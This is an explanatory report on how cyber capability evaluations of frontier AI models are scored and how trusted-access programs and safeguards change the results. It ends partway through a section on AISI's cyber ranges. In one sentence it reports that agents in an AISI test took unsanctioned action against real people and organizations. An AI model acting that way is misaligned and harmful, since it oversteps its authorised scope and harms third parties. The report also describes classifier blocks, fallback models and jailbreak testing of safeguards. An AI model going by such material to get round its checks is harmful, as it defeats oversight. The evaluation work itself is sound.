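# Cyber capability evaluations of frontier AI models and the effect of trusted-access programs on their results

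## What a cyber evaluation measures and where access enters the score

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do the work of a hacker or security researcher: finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, and breaking into computer networks. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them to judge how much damage a model could do if misused, and independent companies run them to publish rankings. A model's results can differ widely depending on the access its user has. On the 5 November 2026 leaderboard of Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where models find and patch bugs in open-source software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.36% by default and 74.58% with the access Anthropic gives to verified security professionals.

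Both figures belong to the same model and differ because of how much security work the developer lets it do. In 2026 developers began to release their most capable models with filters that block much offensive security work, and they set up trusted-access programs that give verified security professionals a model with fewer restrictions. To interpret a cyber score, a reader has to know what tasks the model was given and what access the tester had.

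### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its makers did not intend. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it, which often crashes the software. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running their own code on the victim's machine.

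OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that illustrates the difference between these steps. The vulnerability was that part of V8 skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. A script that made V8 use that number as a position in an array, and so reach memory outside the array, would be a proof of concept. V8 confines this kind of damage to a walled-off region of memory, and escaping that region generally takes a second vulnerability. OpenAI's researchers, working with one of the company's models, found both vulnerabilities, which together made a full exploit possible. Some benchmarks stop at the proof of concept and others require the exploit because a model can be good at producing crashes and poor at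 the later steps.

Attackers usually want to control more than one program on one machine. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, divides an attack on a network into seven stages. The attacker scans the target, gets in, secures a stable foothold, obtains passwords or other credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to further machines and finally reaches the objective, typically control of the system that manages the whole network's accounts. Some stages need an exploit, while others can be done with a stolen password. An intrusion is hard because the attacker has to link the stages, and getting stuck at a late one can waste hours of earlier work.

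### The parts of a test

The oldest common type of cyber evaluation task is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a chain of attack steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a range called "The Last Ones" with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it, and explains that even expert-level CTFs only test particular skills in isolation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly says of its own CTF results that a strong score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model could help real attackers.

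A language model only produces text, so a tester needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to turn that text into action. The scaffold gives the model tools and memory, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and repeats. Vals AI uses a simple public scaffold called mini-swe-agent. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model, and the Beam report calls its CTF score "a property of the harness as much as of the model".

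The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It can greatly affect a model's score. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that the cap, together with a simple scaffold, understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would still improve with more. Other testers limit the number of turns instead. When OpenAI doubled the limit from 300 turns to 600 on a test of exploit writing, the gap between the two models it was comparing narrowed.

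Models behave differently from one run to the next, so testers give them several attempts, and the reported result depends on how they combine those attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Testers could accurately report that the model solved the range, that it succeeded 30% of the time, or that it completed 69% of the attack on average. A later checkpoint (a version of the model saved during or after training) finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, so the model's name alone does not identify which system a score belongs to.

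Finally, the grader is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Grading a CTF is trivial because the flag either matches or it doesn't. Proofs of concept need a more careful check. Vals AI's grader generally requires the input to crash the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one, which rules out inputs that trigger some other bug. Open-ended work is harder to grade. One of OpenAI's internal tests asks a model to find vulnerabilities and write them up, and it awards points partly for the quality of the report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security work, scored lower on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. OpenAI believes this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

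A test also becomes less useful when it saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. AISI's suite of short tasks is close to saturation. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are so high that the institute can no longer calculate the measure it wants. Testers usually report the conditions behind a score, such as the cap, in a footnote or method statement that is easy to skip. This report calls that text the evaluation note, and much of what follows depends on it.

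### Layers between a model and its score

Two testers who use the same task, scaffold, budget and grader can still get different scores, because the model may decline the task or a filter may stop it.

A model refusal comes from the model's own training, which leads it to decline certain requests. A system-level safeguard is a filter outside the model, usually a classifier (a smaller program trained to recognise certain kinds of content), that blocks or reroutes requests it flags. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of both, in which a user asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published vulnerability in a popular web framework. A user with default access may get an automatic notice from the filter about possible cybersecurity risk, or the request may reach GPT-5.5, which declines to write the exploit and offers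 a version scanner and detection rules instead. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but declines a follow-up request for a test against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant with more permissive training, complies with that request.

Some developers add a fallback, in which a less capable model answers flagged requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works for Claude Opus 5.5. Classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag offensive work such as exploit generation or penetration testing (an authorized attack on a system to find its weak points), the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and it remains the active model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.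 The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps. Customers who use the API (the interface for other programs) get a fallback only if they configure one; otherwise, a flagged request stops. A benchmark run through the API can therefore produce a different score from the same questions typed into the app.

A filter with a low error rate may seem mild in a chat but can still ruin a long agent run. An agent working on a security problem may send dozens of requests, and any of them can trip a classifier. If a filter blocked 1% of requests at random, a run of 50 requests would finish without a block only about 60% of the time. Real blocks are not random, so this figure is only an illustration.

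Programs differ in which safeguards they remove for verified users. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier removes the system-level safeguards but leaves the model's own refusals in place. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue still declines to write a tool that bypasses the password prompts of Apple's Keychain. For work of that kind, OpenAI has a higher tier, Daybreak Red, which provides a separately trained model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adjusts the safeguards by user tier, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter model refusals and classifier blocks. Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier.

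AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the government institute, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' cyber classifiers to find the most a model can do. The report mentions classifiers and filters but not refusals that come from training, some of which may still lower AISI's scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated network, but adds that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they would be in public deployment.

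These arrangements make up a user's access level, the set of safeguards that applies to that user. The level can be the default, a verified tier, or a tester's configuration with safeguards off. The concept barely applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. As AISI points out, once such a model is public, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

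### Three quantities in one number

A cyber score can mix up three things. The first is unrestricted capability, or what the model can do without safeguards or other limits. Tests with the safeguards off come closest to measuring it, although a small token budget or a weak scaffold will still lower the result. The second is usable capability, or what a user at a given access level can get from the model. This is the relevant figure for a security team choosing a tool. The third is safeguard strength, or how well the refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get around them.

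Measuring safeguard strength requires separate tests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. An ordinary benchmark cannot produce such a figure because its scaffold makes requests plainly, without trying to get past the filter. Stronger safeguards can also reduce the capability available to honest users, even though the underlying model stays the same. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks one reported attack technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

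Confusing these quantities can reverse a ranking. On the November CyberBench leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31%. Yet *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluation company Irregular, found Astra stronger on all three of Irregular's test suites. On the suite that requires a complete attack, the average success rate was 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Blocked requests are the most likely explanation for Astra's low place on the leaderboard, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures and Astra's runs lasted about four minutes on average, against almost eleven for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who took the leaderboard as a measure of unrestricted capability would conclude that Astra was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

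### The basic formula

A little algebra helps to separate the model's skill from the effect of the blocks. Let *c* be the completion rate, the share of requests that a model answers, whether or not the answer works. Treat each task as one request. Let *s* be the success rate on the tasks the model answers. If refusals count as failures, then

score = *c* · *s*

If a fallback model answers the remaining tasks and succeeds on a share *f* of them, then

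score = *c* · *s* + (1 − *c*) · *f*

If the requested model answers 60% of tasks and solves 80% of those, its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 48%. If a fallback model receives the other 40% of tasks and solves half of them, the score rises to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, or 68%. The extra 20 points come from the fallback model. Vals AI marks results that a fallback affected, and its table has a switch that counts the affected tasks as failures.

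A score of 48% could come from the model just described, or from one that answers every task and solves a little under half. Unless the tester also publishes the completion rate, a reader can't tell a capable model behind strict filters from a mediocre one with no filters.

Estimating unrestricted capability from *c* and *s* requires an assumption about the refused tasks. The model in the example would score 80% without blocking only if the refused tasks are no harder than the others. There is reason to doubt this, since filters mostly target exploit writing and penetration testing and tend to let code review through. If the model could solve only 40% of the refused tasks, its unrestricted score would be 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, or 64%. Similarly, *f* must be the fallback model's success rate on the refused tasks, not its average over the whole benchmark.

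A change of access level can also change *s*. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable, so comparing the two should mostly show a difference in *c*. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to write better exploits. If that model outscores GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark, the gap may come from its access, its skill or both.

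## What the trusted-access programs unlock, and for whom

A developer can give verified security professionals more freedom in two ways. It can offer an access setting that relaxes the filters around a model without changing the model itself, or it can train a separate cyber model to refuse less and often to do security work better. OpenAI does both, while Anthropic relies on access settings in its Cyber Verification Program.

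The difference matters when comparing scores, because a separately trained model may be more skilled as well as more permissive. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, its newest model of this kind, outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but if it is right, lifting Astra's restrictions would not make it as capable as GPT-6 Cyber.

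### OpenAI: from identity checks to Daybreak

By December 2025 OpenAI was preparing a trusted-access program. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. Individuals went through an automated identity check, while organizations that wanted more permissive models needed a limited partnership with OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April OpenAI extended the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. It refused fewer requests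 than the standard model and could analyze compiled software without its source code.

On 7 May OpenAI set out three levels of access. The first was the default, for general use. The second gave verified users GPT-5.5 with looser classifiers for defensive work such as malware analysis and patch checking. Its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties. The third was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure whose work includes authorized attacks.

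The name GPT-5.5-Cyber covers two releases. The May preview was mainly a more permissive GPT-5.5. The full version came out in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a post that TestingCatalog reproduces. SQ Magazine reports that the full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Fewer refusals may explain part of that gap, but a result for the preview is still a poor guide to the full version.

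On 10 August OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which lifted the filters on general models, and Daybreak Red, which offered separately trained cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on frontier models. With Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all requests for the most offensive work.

Red now also reduces refusals on general models, including several that Blue alone does not unlock. The table shows the arrangements that OpenAI listed on 30 November 2026.

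| Model | Default access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
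| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Daybreak Red is therefore the tier that gives access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that Daybreak customers got the model before its broad release. Most Blue users, however, get it with standard safeguards. On 21 November, OpenAI still reserved reduced refusals on Astra for Red customers and said it was working on extending them to Blue. By 30 November, it had extended them only to Blue users in organizations with Red approval. Red leaves some safeguards in place, so a Red customer's results may still fall short of those from a government institute that tests with the classifiers off.

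OpenAI restricts access to its most specialized model even among Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced the model, which finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities and is trained to stay within the scope researchers set. At launch, only a limited group of Red customers received it, though OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them that day. OpenAI planned to offer the new model to every Red customer within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, but organizations still needed separate approval at the end of November.

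### Anthropic: from a closed group to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). The project had about 50 participants at launch. In June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

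The Cyber Verification Program was open to a wider range of security professionals but covered less powerful models. The first model it covered was Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, and security companies were announcing their admission by 11 May, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The program then had a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone, but approval unblocked "high risk dual use", meaning work such as exploiting a vulnerability, which has legitimate defensive purposes but could also help an attacker. Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), gives the examples of basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks that test an organization's defenses) and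 bug bounty work, in which researchers report flaws for a reward.

In June Anthropic released one Mythos-class model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block dual-use cyber work, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the restricted group that already had Mythos Preview. The wider program gained access to Mythos models in October, when Anthropic replaced the program's single access level with three tiers. All three tiers cover Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models in those families.

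| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 |

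Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

A score obtained "with Cyber Verification Program access" could come from the old single level or from any of the three new tiers. The tier probably matters most for tests of exploit writing. Defense Access covers checking that a vulnerability is real, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access, so a model tested in the lower tier might confirm a vulnerability and then be blocked from writing the exploit.

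### What applicants have to show

Both companies verify users' identities. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organizations for their legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue users after finding a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

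Login security is strict because a stolen account would give an attacker the same freedom as its owner. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. Anthropic's Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept static or long-lived API keys. For Red Team Access, an organization must also attest that it controls its employees' devices, restricts outbound network traffic and runs background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

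Anthropic wants Red Team applicants to prove that attacking systems is part of their job. A penetration testing firm can show a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or an accreditation from a recognized body. A small firm with neither can still apply if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, has public information about its services and can show recent client work. An in-house team has to document its company's security program and its own experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. OpenAI has less specific criteria. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

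Individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers of either program. In August OpenAI said both Blue and Red were available to approved individuals as well as organizations. By November only businesses could apply for Red, although some individuals had access as exceptions.

The companies also differ on data retention. Anthropic requires it for everyone in the program to monitor for misuse, except organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement. GPT-6 Cyber customers with this arrangement must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

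Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, in depth and in collaboration with the US government. OpenAI's published conditions for Red include no such review. Anthropic sets no target time for Specialized Access decisions, compared with two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. In all tiers, it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to provide access.

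### Who can test a model, and at what level

These rules largely determine which scores an independent tester can produce. An individual researcher can test Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1 with Defense Access, and GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak Blue. The same researcher can normally test GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only under standard safeguards. A researcher in a region without Daybreak must test every OpenAI model under those safeguards.

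Universities can apply to Anthropic as organizations, but they may struggle to get Red Team Access because the evidence Anthropic asks for suits penetration testing firms and in-house red teams better than laboratories that write benchmarks. Companies that only evaluate AI models could have the same difficulty. These testers may be able to measure how well a model validates vulnerabilities but have to leave tests of exploit writing to organizations with higher access.

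Neither company's help pages mention benchmarking. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and a benchmark that runs on the tester's own machines seems to qualify. Anthropic's standard approval covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw privately so its owner can fix it before publication). Anthropic requires separate approval to use the program in services for customers, and OpenAI does not let Daybreak users extend their access to third parties.

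The agreements that users accept may also restrict what they can publish. Mondoo, a security company in Anthropic's program, mentions the program's "confidentiality" requirements but does not explain them. Vals AI lists a score for Claude Opus 5.5 with verified access on its public leaderboard, so the requirements have not prevented all publication.

Data retention is a problem for benchmark makers who keep their tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. To test a model through Anthropic's program, they generally have to let Anthropic store their requests, which contain the tasks. OpenAI has told customers that they can continue to opt out of having their Daybreak data used for training, according to The Vanguard USA. Testers who opt out still have to trust OpenAI with their tasks.

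Even an approved tester can accidentally measure the wrong access level. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it before users can turn it on. In OpenAI's API, the tester chooses the model in one field and the access program in another. With earlier models, leaving the access program field empty applies the tester's highest available tier, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra it applies standard safeguards. An older interface, Chat Completions, always applies standard safeguards to Terra, even for approved testers. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from Terra does not confirm that Daybreak is on.

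Testers can also mistake which model they are testing. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, an alias for the company's advanced cyber models, pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber in September. If OpenAI changes the model behind the alias, runs from before and after the change will not be comparable. Selecting Red as the access program does not change the model. A tester who requests Astra with Red switched on gets Astra with fewer refusals, and has to request GPT-6 Cyber by name to test it.

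In Anthropic's Console, the control panel for API customers, an administrator has to assign the program to a workspace other than the default one. If the organization exceeds its user limit, which counts every administrator, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit. A long benchmark could therefore start at one access level and finish at another, so an evaluation note should give the exact model, access setting and run dates. Testers should also count blocked requests separately from failed attempts. Some of OpenAI's blocks are easy to identify because they produce an API error labelled `cyber_policy`.

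### The argument over gating

The main argument for gating is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that early access to Mythos let selected organizations find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that a model able to write exploits as well as patches would invite misuse if anyone could use it, but argues that the protection is temporary and uneven. The companies with access depend on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget, and those projects will still have to cope when equivalent models become widely accessible.

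Anthropic and OpenAI both offer subsidies. Anthropic has a $35 million fund of usage credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidized access, but does not guarantee funding or a particular model. Credits make the tools cheaper but don't change who qualifies for them. A volunteer maintainer can use Defense Access to get help validating a bug, but cannot apply as an individual for the tier that permits exploit development.

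Another complaint is about the power these programs give AI companies. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that AI companies had begun to influence which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in an industry where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it uses objective criteria, including identity checks, so that legitimate users of any size can qualify. Anthropic's detailed list of the evidence applicants need also makes its decisions more predictable. But both companies make the final decision themselves and may still turn down applicants who meet the listed requirements.

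Some security researchers also object that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. TechCrunch reported this complaint, according to The Vanguard USA. The complaint is weaker if open-weight models are far behind the restricted ones, because gating then keeps an advantage away from attackers. If open-weight models are nearly as good, gating mostly slows down defenders who follow the rules.

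Anthropic has tried to reduce this drawback by letting more people benefit from Mythos without controlling it. It argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. In its Claude Security product, a customer selects a code repository, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This suits a company that wants to fix its software, but it does not help a penetration tester who needs to carry out an attack or a researcher who wants to measure how well Mythos 5 can do so.

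## Government tests: short security tasks and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the few outside testers that can measure how well a frontier model attacks systems when the developer's filters are off. Its published results are among the best public evidence of unrestricted capability. AISI tests models on a suite of short tasks and a set of simulated networks called cyber ranges.

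### The access AISI has

According to OpenAI, when AISI tested OpenAI's models on AISI's ranges with the classifiers disabled, it left internet access on so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Internet access can affect a score, because an agent that has it can download a published exploit instead of writing one. AISI kept the internet off for its newest range, Zero Energy, after agents in one of its other tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Two AISI results can therefore come from different conditions even if the safeguards were off for both.

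AISI can still run into model refusals. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI repeated those tasks a few times until the model attempted them.

AISI tests the strength of safeguards separately. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

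### Short tasks in four tiers

AISI's suite had 95 short tasks in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and has since grown to 96. The tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. It sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need, and compares new models with old ones on a subset of 70 tasks.

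| Tier | Typical human experience | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models have moved up these tiers quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. By February 2026 the leading models solved all the basic tasks, and GPT-5.5 later solved about 99% of practitioner tasks, so only the expert tier still separates the best models.

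The table shows the expert-tier scores that AISI published in its GPT-5.5 evaluation at the end of April 2026, with its margins of uncertainty.

| Model | Success rate on expert tasks | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | ±8.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | ±8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | ±9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | ±10.0 |

To compare two scores, a reader can combine their margins by adding the squares and taking the square root. For GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, this gives √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 11.8 points. That is about four times the 2.8-point gap between them, so the gap is not evidence that either model is better. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 22.8 points, which is more than their combined margin of 12.8.

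GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 would be clear if the margins in the table are 95% intervals, but would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance if they are single standard errors. All four scores match whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts (75, 72, 55 and 51), which suggests that AISI used 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each. If every attempt were independent, a 95% interval would be about ±9 points, close to the margins in the table. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 105 attempts at 21 tasks provide less information than 105 attempts at different tasks. Allowing for this, a single standard error could be 8 to 10 points, which also fits the table.

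All four models faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise than comparing averages. The averages alone suggest that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed about equally well, and that both probably outperformed GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

A single model's score can shift between publications. In its first post on Mythos Preview, also in April, AISI reported 73% on expert tasks, against 68.6% in the later comparison. The difference is well within the margin of error, but GPT-5.5's 71.4% falls between the two scores, so the models' ranking depends on which Mythos Preview score is used.

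### How AISI calculates a time horizon

A success rate depends on how many easy and hard tasks the suite contains. A time horizon instead measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. AISI estimates, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

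AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. It then runs the models, with up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often they succeed on tasks of different lengths.

The next step is to find the task length at which the success rate would be 80%. Researchers typically do this by fitting a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

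ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂ *t*

The data determine *a*, which reflects how capable the model is, and *b*, which reflects how quickly it becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*). For a hypothetical model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.7, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Because the threshold alone makes a fourfold difference here, one tester's 50% horizon is not comparable with another's 80% horizon.

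To estimate the uncertainty, AISI draws 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs, and recalculates the horizon for each. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time, which gives a doubling time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

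The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it does not depend on any one model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research nonprofit that measures time horizons in software engineering. The agreement is reassuring, but both series apply the same basic method to many of the same kinds of model, so they could share the same errors.

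The token cap is low even by AISI's own standards. The institute allowed 50 million tokens, 20 times as many, on practitioner and expert tasks in the Mythos Preview evaluation. The cap lowers the horizons and probably also affects the trend. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap holds them back more than older ones and may make progress look slower than it is. In later research on token budgets, summarized on its blog, AISI found that raising the cap changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

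### Too few long tasks

The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has only a few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

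Calculating a model's horizon requires finding the task length at which it starts to fail. If the model keeps succeeding at the longest tasks, the data can show that its horizon is long but not how long. Solving six eight-hour tasks also doesn't prove high reliability at that length, because a model that could solve only 61% of all eight-hour tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving six picked at random. Shorter tasks add some information to the fit, but only if the model's success rate follows the assumed curve as tasks get longer.

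Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens, yet it failed almost a third of its attempts at expert tasks. One possible reason is that the task sets differ, but length and required expertise are also different kinds of difficulty. A model may quickly complete the laborious steps of a long task but fail a shorter one because it never has the idea the task depends on. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard.

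### Two ranges with planted weaknesses

AISI's first study of its ranges, by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), tested seven language models on two ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower".

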